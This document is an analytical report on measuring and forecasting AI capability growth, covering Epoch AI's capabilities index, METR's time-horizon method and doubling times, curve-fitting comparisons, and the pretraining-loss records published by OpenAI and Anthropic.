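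The starting point is a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It has many gaps, since old models never took the new tests and few people bother to run new models on the old ones. Lewis counts about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. The method assumes that each model m has a single capability, C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score is

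score = 1/(1 + exp(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on it have capabilities of −1, 0 and 2, respectively. If the model with a capability of 2 scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, that benchmark must have a difficulty of 3. A new model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark then has a capability of 3. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy benchmark, even if it never took it. Putting both benchmarks on one scale depends on models that took both, so the gaps in the table are a weakness.

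The equation also shows what a step on the scale means. Rearranged, it reads

ln(score/(1 − score)) = α_b·(C_m − D_b)

On any given benchmark, one more unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, exp(α_b), where α_b is the benchmark's slope. The factor is 2.7 for a slope of 1 and 7.4 for a slope of 2. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale. A model at 150 is therefore not twice as capable as one at 75, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

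Changing the zero and the unit doesn't distort a trend. Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the formula. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. This matters little for the broad picture, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. More seriously, the method requires every benchmark to follow the same S-shape apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, and the distances between them could be almost anything.

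The benchmarks are also not independent of the models, because researchers design and choose tests that distinguish between the models available at the time. In 2024, developers began to release models trained to reason at length, and researchers began to publish many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the earlier ones. The index also began to rise faster at about that time. Some of the faster rise could be real acceleration, and some could come from a shift in the tests towards what the newest models do best. Lewis regards the evidence for the second explanation as only suggestive.

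### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed a unit that has a meaning outside the tests. The version of the suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied has 228 tasks, most of them in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. METR hired software engineers to do the tasks and timed them, typically with about four attempts at each task. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid successes, it used an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then tried the tasks several times under the same instructions, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model took.

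METR fits a curve to each model's results that relates its probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

The constant a reflects how capable the model is, and b is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. The 80% horizon is shorter by ln(4)/b doublings, because an 80% chance of success means odds of four to one.

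*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap is 2.45 doublings, so b is about 0.57, and each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by 43%. On an eight-hour task, the same curve gives a success rate of about 27%. At 99% success it gives a horizon of half a minute, although the curve is unreliable that far from the middle. The horizon doubles at the same pace at every success rate only if b stays the same across models. If b changes from one generation to the next, the 50% and 80% horizons give different rates of progress.

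Better results can also lower a model's measured horizon. Lewis reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduces its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats the two horizons as summaries of a particular benchmark rather than constants of a model, since they depend on the kind of task and on which people set the human times.

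A task's measured length depends heavily on which people are timed. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired engineers on tasks from METR's code. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or a year of progress at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of a task's length, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. It could change if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

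### Where equal ratios are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models succeeded at it, and let the effect of a doubling vary. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes.

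To check that the bend was not an accident of the sample, they divided the tasks into 79 families of similar problems and predicted the results for families left out of the fit. The curve with the bend did better than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures, though for most individual models the difference was too small to be certain. The improvement came mainly from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

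In the flat stretch, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens a model's horizon, which is why going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the next tenfold increase. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within this stretch, so a slight change in its success rate could shift that estimate considerably.

The reanalysis also supports METR's trend. Its statistical model estimates each AI's ability directly, on a log-odds scale, before converting it into minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities to fit on METR's chart, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the reanalysis's corrected horizons did. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on this set of tasks, even where its labels in minutes are off. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

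The longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that point, and there could be another flat stretch or a steep one. A forecast that counts seven doublings to a working year of 2,000 hours assumes that the doublings are about equally difficult, even though most of them lie beyond the measured tasks. At the present rate of improvement, the milestone will arrive earlier than forecast if the steps up to a month are unusually easy, and later if they are unusually hard.

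Human time is also a worse guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time had little relation to AI success on questions about videos, and another study that found it a weak predictor for tasks from across the labour market. Within software, METR rated its tasks for messiness, meaning how much they shared the complications of real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original analysis succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are old now, but the gap between messy and tidy tasks suggests that a horizon measured on tidy ones overstates the length of real jobs a model can do, as Naam later argued from company data.

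### Tasks without a quick check

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new tests of AI capability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The exponential trend continued on coding tasks.

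The difference probably comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and the training process rewards it when it succeeds. This works well when a program can check the answer within seconds, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use when people disagree about what counts as success, or when the result takes months to appear, as when choosing a new research direction. The results on METR's two tasks fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the tasks test judgement without varying how long feedback takes.

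AI research includes both kinds of task, which is a problem for forecasts of its automation. Writing and debugging the code for an experiment resembles METR's software tasks, while deciding which experiment is worth running resembles the tasks on which models did badly. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, it may determine when AI research is automated, and the fast doubling time measured on code would be the wrong rate to use in the formula. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the new kind of evaluation and said that much more work was needed.

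The judgement tasks don't yet provide their own rate of improvement. Like a score no better than guessing, a count of zero useful designs doesn't show whether the best model came close or was years away. To fit a trend, METR would have to grade the designs on a finer scale and repeat the exercise with several generations of models.

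## How fast capability has improved since 2019

METR has twice revised its estimate of how fast time horizons grow. Both times, it found that recent models were improving faster than it had previously estimated.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, gave the original estimate. According to a news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), METR tested 12 models on 170 software tasks that took people between two seconds and eight hours. Horizons doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. They rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about two hours for o3 in April 2025. On that trend, models would manage month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. METR noted at the time that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it based the faster rate on only six data points.

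*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for even faster progress because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by that summer. GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes.

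METR (2026) then introduced Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. It left out models that were no longer available, needed different software to run, or had never been close to the frontier. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months, but horizons since 2024 had grown roughly tenfold a year, or doubled every 3.6 months. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on METR's chart before its latest update at four months. The exact doubling time depends on where the trend line starts and on the mix of tasks.

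### When models outgrow the tasks

The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Even so, the extra tasks lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

It would be hard to estimate the horizon much more precisely with so few long tasks. If a model succeeds on half of 31 independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 9 percentage points. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, where each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%, the 95% interval for the horizon extends by a factor of about 2.4 in each direction. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens METR's intervals by another 14%.

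The new tasks soon became too easy as well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate rose from about five hours to about 12. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of less than two months. But the interval Cotra quotes for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a doubling every three weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks. METR added its last point to the old chart, for Claude Mythos, in May 2026.

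In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a new suite with far longer tasks and gave the doubling time as 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that refers to a 50% success rate, it fits the new doubling time well. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so going from its 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours took at most 15 months, or 3.7 months per doubling. This is only a rough check because METR changed the tasks in between.

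A longer comparison depends less on any one model. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. The horizon doubled every 7.1 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (6.9 doublings in 49 months) and every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 (7.5 doublings in 35 months). The low and high ends of Opus 4.6's interval change the second figure to 5.5 and 3.5 months, so the horizon grew faster after GPT-4 even at the low end.

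Some of that extra speed may come from the tasks. GPT-4 started in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, and models could cross that stretch with a small gain in ability. The flat stretch can't explain the pace since GPT-5, which was already well past 30 minutes.

### The change of pace on Epoch's index

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. When Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores, the slope increased by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

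The raw scores show a similar pattern. The highest score on the index was 109 in December 2021 (Google's GLaM), 126 at the end of 2023 (GPT-4) and 154 at the end of 2025 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro). It therefore rose by 17 points in the first two years and by 28 in the next two.

The early scores are much less certain than the recent ones because older models were run on fewer of the tests. GLaM's confidence interval runs from 89 to 116 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's runs from 152 to 158. If GLaM's true score were 98, the two gains would be equal and there would be no acceleration. Epoch AI's estimate draws on many models, so it is more reliable than this comparison of three, but the size of the speed-up still depends partly on how well the index measures models released before the speed-up.

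### Straight, bent and accelerating curves

A forecaster who accepts that progress sped up must also decide whether the rate rose once or is still rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves to address this question. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
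| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Bent line | Straight, with at most one bend | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises by a shrinking percentage |
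| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) | Approaches a fixed percentage rise in y |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For METR's measure, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time and an exponential curve means a doubling time that keeps getting shorter.

A curve with more constants can usually match past data more closely, even when the extra bends only reflect noise. Epoch AI therefore tested each curve on later data that had not been used to fit it. It fitted the curves to the earliest four or five data points, predicted the later ones, added one more point to the fit, and repeated this until the data ran out. Its main criterion was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. It also checked whether dropping a model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve performed best.

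Epoch AI repeated the comparison on four versions of the data and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One version included only models that beat every earlier release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the frontier a score for every day, and one of these filled the gaps between record scores with straight lines so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

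Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the capabilities index, METR's horizon, and an index built from several mathematics tests. The reasoning split did best on these three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI does not claim to know the precise rate.

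WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, was the exception, with results that a single straight line fitted best. Developers may have put less effort into training models for such restricted conditions. The comparison could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers.

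When the index is broken down by company, the scores somewhat favor a line with a bend over one that keeps getting steeper. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no change that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's scores look roughly straight before and after its own bend, so a smooth curve through whichever company leads at each point could make two separate speed-ups look like continuing acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up matches a METR finding, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. The data after Anthropic's bend are sparse, and what looks like a straight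 line could easily be the start of a curve.

Testing forecasts six months ahead also can't settle what will happen over several years. Suppose the horizon now grows by 3.33 doublings a year, and let N be the number of doublings from today. One possible curve is an exponential whose rate rises by a continuous 0.5 a year:

N(t) = 6.67·(exp(0.5t) − 1)

Another is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in three years:

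N(t) = 30/(3 − t) − 10

Over the past four years, the horizons on these curves differ by at most about 16%, far less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. The exponential reaches seven doublings after 1.4 years and the hyperbola after 1.2, compared with 2.1 years at a constant rate. After two years, the exponential predicts 11 doublings and the hyperbola 20. After three, the exponential predicts 23 and the hyperbola no longer gives a finite value. A model that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so this prediction is less absurd than it sounds. But the hyperbola fits only slightly better, which is weak evidence for choosing it when there is so little data.

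Observers have also rejected curves too quickly. In a discussion recorded by tdo, one commenter called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI. That curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, which would have required a 9.6-fold increase in under five months. This was a good reason to doubt that curve, but many accelerating curves that start more slowly remained possible.

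### Why an S-curve is hard to see coming

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. Growth that runs into a ceiling often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which for a time horizon H can be written as

H(t) = K/(1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d))

K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (where the horizon reaches half of K), and d is the initial doubling time. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly exponential. The table compares the two curves for a ceiling of 256 hours.

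| Time from the midpoint, in initial doubling times | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 8 hours | 7.8 hours | 3% |
| −4 | 16 hours | 15 hours | 6% |
| −3 | 32 hours | 28 hours | 11% |
| −2 | 64 hours | 51 hours | 20% |
| −1 | 128 hours | 85 hours | 33% |
| 0 | 256 hours | 128 hours | 50% |
| +2 | 1,024 hours | 205 hours | 80% |

The growth rate falls by the same percentages. When the horizon on the S-curve is 51 hours, it is growing 20% more slowly than at the start. A forecaster would struggle to notice this, because growth can be 20% slower over one run of ordinary releases than over the last. With an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, even the twofold gap at the midpoint would be within the error of one measurement.

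The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. At a horizon of about 16 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 256 hours is 6% below the exponential, and one with a ceiling of 2,560 hours is 0.6% below it. No existing measurement could distinguish the two curves, even though models never reach two months of work under the lower ceiling and eventually exceed a year under the higher one. If the doubling time starts at 3.6 months, making the ceiling ten times higher delays the curve's midpoint by only one year.

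Scores on Epoch AI's index have risen faster since 2024, but they could still be following an S-curve, which gets steeper until its midpoint.

A credible fit of a curve that levels off would need data from beyond the midpoint, where growth has fallen by at least half and stayed there for several releases. Its estimate of the ceiling should barely change when a few models are added or removed, and it should predict the performance of later models better than a straight line does. The slowdown would also have to appear on tests that still have many unsolved tasks, because scores on a nearly solved test level off however fast models are improving. A forecaster without such data could still argue for a ceiling, but would have to base the argument on something other than the shape of the curve, such as a shortage of chips or money.

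### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The in-house data from OpenAI and Google come from real work rather than benchmark tasks. Naam compares them with METR-style horizons converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Matching the models at an 80% success rate gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the horizons in *AI 2027*, the ratios are 111 and 114.

Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the whole frontier on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. If the matched ratios use the same internal estimates, the converted horizons for the companies' own models are between six and seven hours.

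Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and METR has found something similar in software. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, for reasons such as poor code quality.

Naam records three replies to the critique, the first being that Epoch AI's index may not be the ideal measure. An ordinary error in a score is too small to explain the gap. The index rose about 14 points a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the horizon doubled about three times a year, so one doubling corresponds to between four and five points. A 33-fold overestimate is five doublings, or more than 20 points, which is about the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The result of the conversion is also similar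 to METR's direct measurements. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of one working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This could explain why the ratios rise from 33 and 41 to 133 and 177 when Naam switches to the best models available anywhere, but not the original 33 and 41, which compare like with like. Anthropic has not published comparable data on its own work, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

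The remaining reply, that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, could explain much more of the gap. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, perhaps because a necessary file is missing, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this makes the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter. If 19% are impossible, the model must succeed on 99% of the others, and its horizon is about 40 times shorter. At 20%, it must succeed on all the others, and no task is short enough to guarantee success, so it has no 80% horizon. A fitted curve is unreliable so close to perfect success, but the calculation shows how a modest share of impossible tasks could produce a gap as large as Naam's.

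Comparing the 50% horizons would help test this explanation, because the same 19% share of impossible tasks would shorten them by a factor of only 1.8. Failures caused by missing files still matter, though, to someone deciding how much work to hand over to AI.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Impossible tasks don't explain this, because if their share stays the same, they shrink every model's horizon by about the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But four months is only long enough for about one doubling at METR's pace, and employees may have given better models harder work. Establishing a slower trend would take a year or more of data on a fixed set of tasks.

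Other evidence suggests that AI has become more useful in real work, although it doesn't give a doubling time. METR found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers, while newer ones made them noticeably faster. The newer result probably understates the gain, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks when they expected AI to speed up the work.

High index scores don't guarantee good results at work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

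### Current rates for different kinds of task

The rate depends on the task and on what models are allowed to do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models answer when they cannot write out their reasoning first. Across 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled only about once a year since 2019. That would be the wrong rate for forecasting most work, where models can reason at length.

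| Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, METR's latest estimate | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Software tasks, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software tasks, METR's long-run trend since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Questions answered without written reasoning | About 12 months | 2 times |
| Real work inside OpenAI | Slower than the benchmarks from June to October 2026 | Unknown |
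| Research judgement | No measured trend | Unknown |

A current doubling time of 3.5 to 5 months is reasonable for well-specified software tasks that a program can check. Progress in mathematics has sped up too, but Epoch AI's index doesn't measure it in working hours. For software, seven months is too slow as an estimate of the current doubling time, though it remains a sensible pessimistic case for a forecaster who expects the gains since 2024 to run out. Seven more doublings would take 2 to 2.9 years at the current pace, and 4.1 years with a seven-month doubling time.

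The benchmark rate is at best an optimistic assumption for a milestone that requires reliable work on messy projects or good judgement about which research to pursue. OpenAI's figures suggest that a slower rate is possible, but they cover too short a period to estimate how much slower.

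## Gains from pretraining and gains from reinforcement learning

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the source of the model's knowledge and later training as what lets the model access it.

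Forecasters need to know which stage produced the recent gains because RL compute has had much more room to grow than pretraining compute. Pretraining has long used most of the training budget, so its compute can grow only about as fast as the budget. RL started from a small share. A developer can raise that share from 1% to 10% without buying more chips, but a second tenfold increase would take the entire budget.

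Suppose the compute budget grows fourfold a year while RL's share rises tenfold a year from 1%. RL compute then grows 40-fold a year, or by 1.6 factors of ten. After 1.7 years RL uses half the budget, and its compute can then grow only about fourfold a year, or by 0.6 factors of ten. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points to a capability score, RL's yearly contribution drops by 62%.

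Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. If pretraining supplied 6 of the 14 points and RL the other 8, the end of the burst in RL gains would reduce the total to about 9 points a year. Progress would slow by about a third but stay above its old pace, and models would keep their existing gains. Nobody has measured the split, so forecasters need other evidence of what each stage contributed.

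### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models back to GPT-3.5. Developers rarely release these figures because competitors can use them to judge how far ahead or behind they are. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use loss to set shared safety limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques merely harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data.

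OpenAI measured log-perplexity (the loss in nats per token) on a fixed sample of its own codebase, which it held out of training so that models couldn't do well by remembering it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

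In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight segments to the pretraining loss record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. The factor of seven also depends on the choice of fit, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

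The first segment smooths over a very uneven record. Most of the early fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the two years from GPT-4 to o3, an early reasoning model, loss fell by less than 0.01. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025, did better, but OpenAI's later releases didn't keep the gain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

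Any forecast stated in loss depends heavily on whether the new pace lasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's internal model from November is at 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take a year and a half to reach 0.70 and another year to reach 0.68. However, the range has no established meaning. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

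### Anthropic's curve falls more evenly

On 4 December Anthropic published its own record, along with a reply by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a safety limit. Anthropic measured loss on different data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

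The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) lists loss values for Anthropic's models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024. The next three versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237. Three unreleased models had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

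机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026. Loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at an annual rate of 0.043 from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model.

That comparison exaggerates the change because it starts from a release date and ends with a model the company has not yet released. If the November model reaches customers after one month, the annual rate since Mythos Preview is 0.038. If it takes three months, the rate is 0.030, which is still about 50% faster than before. Techkoll reports that METR similarly judges that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling.

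### Higher capability at the same loss

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Anthropic compared losses with scores on AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's index. The table uses figures from 机器之心. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little.

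| Model | Pretraining loss, on the company's own data | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

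From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Claude Sonnet gained more than 10 points with no visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

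These comparisons are good evidence that something after pretraining produced the gains. They don't show how much came from RL and how much from inference compute, the compute a model uses when it runs, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer. RL trained them to use that extra reasoning well, so the two effects are hard to separate even in principle.

Lower loss presumably helps too, but the gain from a given reduction in loss varies. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added 50 points even without better RL, but the actual gain was 27. OpenAI's models improved by about 24 points per year between GPT-4o and o3 and by about 17 between o3 and Astra, so capability did not visibly accelerate when loss fell sharply.

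In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, three METR researchers also write that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. They suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the text they write before giving an answer. Models can write as much as they need on both indices, so getting better at this can raise their scores while loss stays flat.

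Suppose the index rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, a better base model supplies 2 points and better use of output tokens supplies 12. In the second, they supply 9 and 5. The index rises steadily even though the main source of its growth has changed. METR offers its explanation as a hypothesis, and loss on OpenAI's code could instead have become a worse guide to everything else. But if METR is right, gains from RL and longer reasoning may already have slowed in 2026, with pretraining making up the difference.

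### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The most dramatic explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does part of the work. The timing is plausible, and if the explanation is right, the fast decline could continue or get faster. Direct evidence is scarce. METR examined this question inside Anthropic, but much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Evidence about Anthropic would in any case be only indirect evidence about the cause of a break at OpenAI.

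A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI did two years of overdue work all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. METR's fitted line bends at almost exactly that time. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were perhaps five or six months apart, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months. OpenAI therefore had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated improvements and then scale up in a few overlapping runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default hypothesis.

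Some rough arithmetic supports gw. The compute exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, combined with an assumed irreducible loss on this code, gives the effective compute needed for a fall in loss. If the irreducible loss is 0.5 nats, going from o3's loss to Astra's takes 11 times the effective compute, an extraordinary increase for the about nine months after the break. But going from GPT-4's loss to Astra's takes only 13 times, spread over 3.7 years, so effective compute only doubled each year. Even if the irreducible loss is 0.6, it grew only 2.7-fold a year. Training compute alone has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, so over the whole period OpenAI's base models did no better than one would expect, and the flat stretch is the strange part of the record. This conclusion depends on an exponent fitted to other text, and an irreducible loss as high as 0.7 would reverse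 it.

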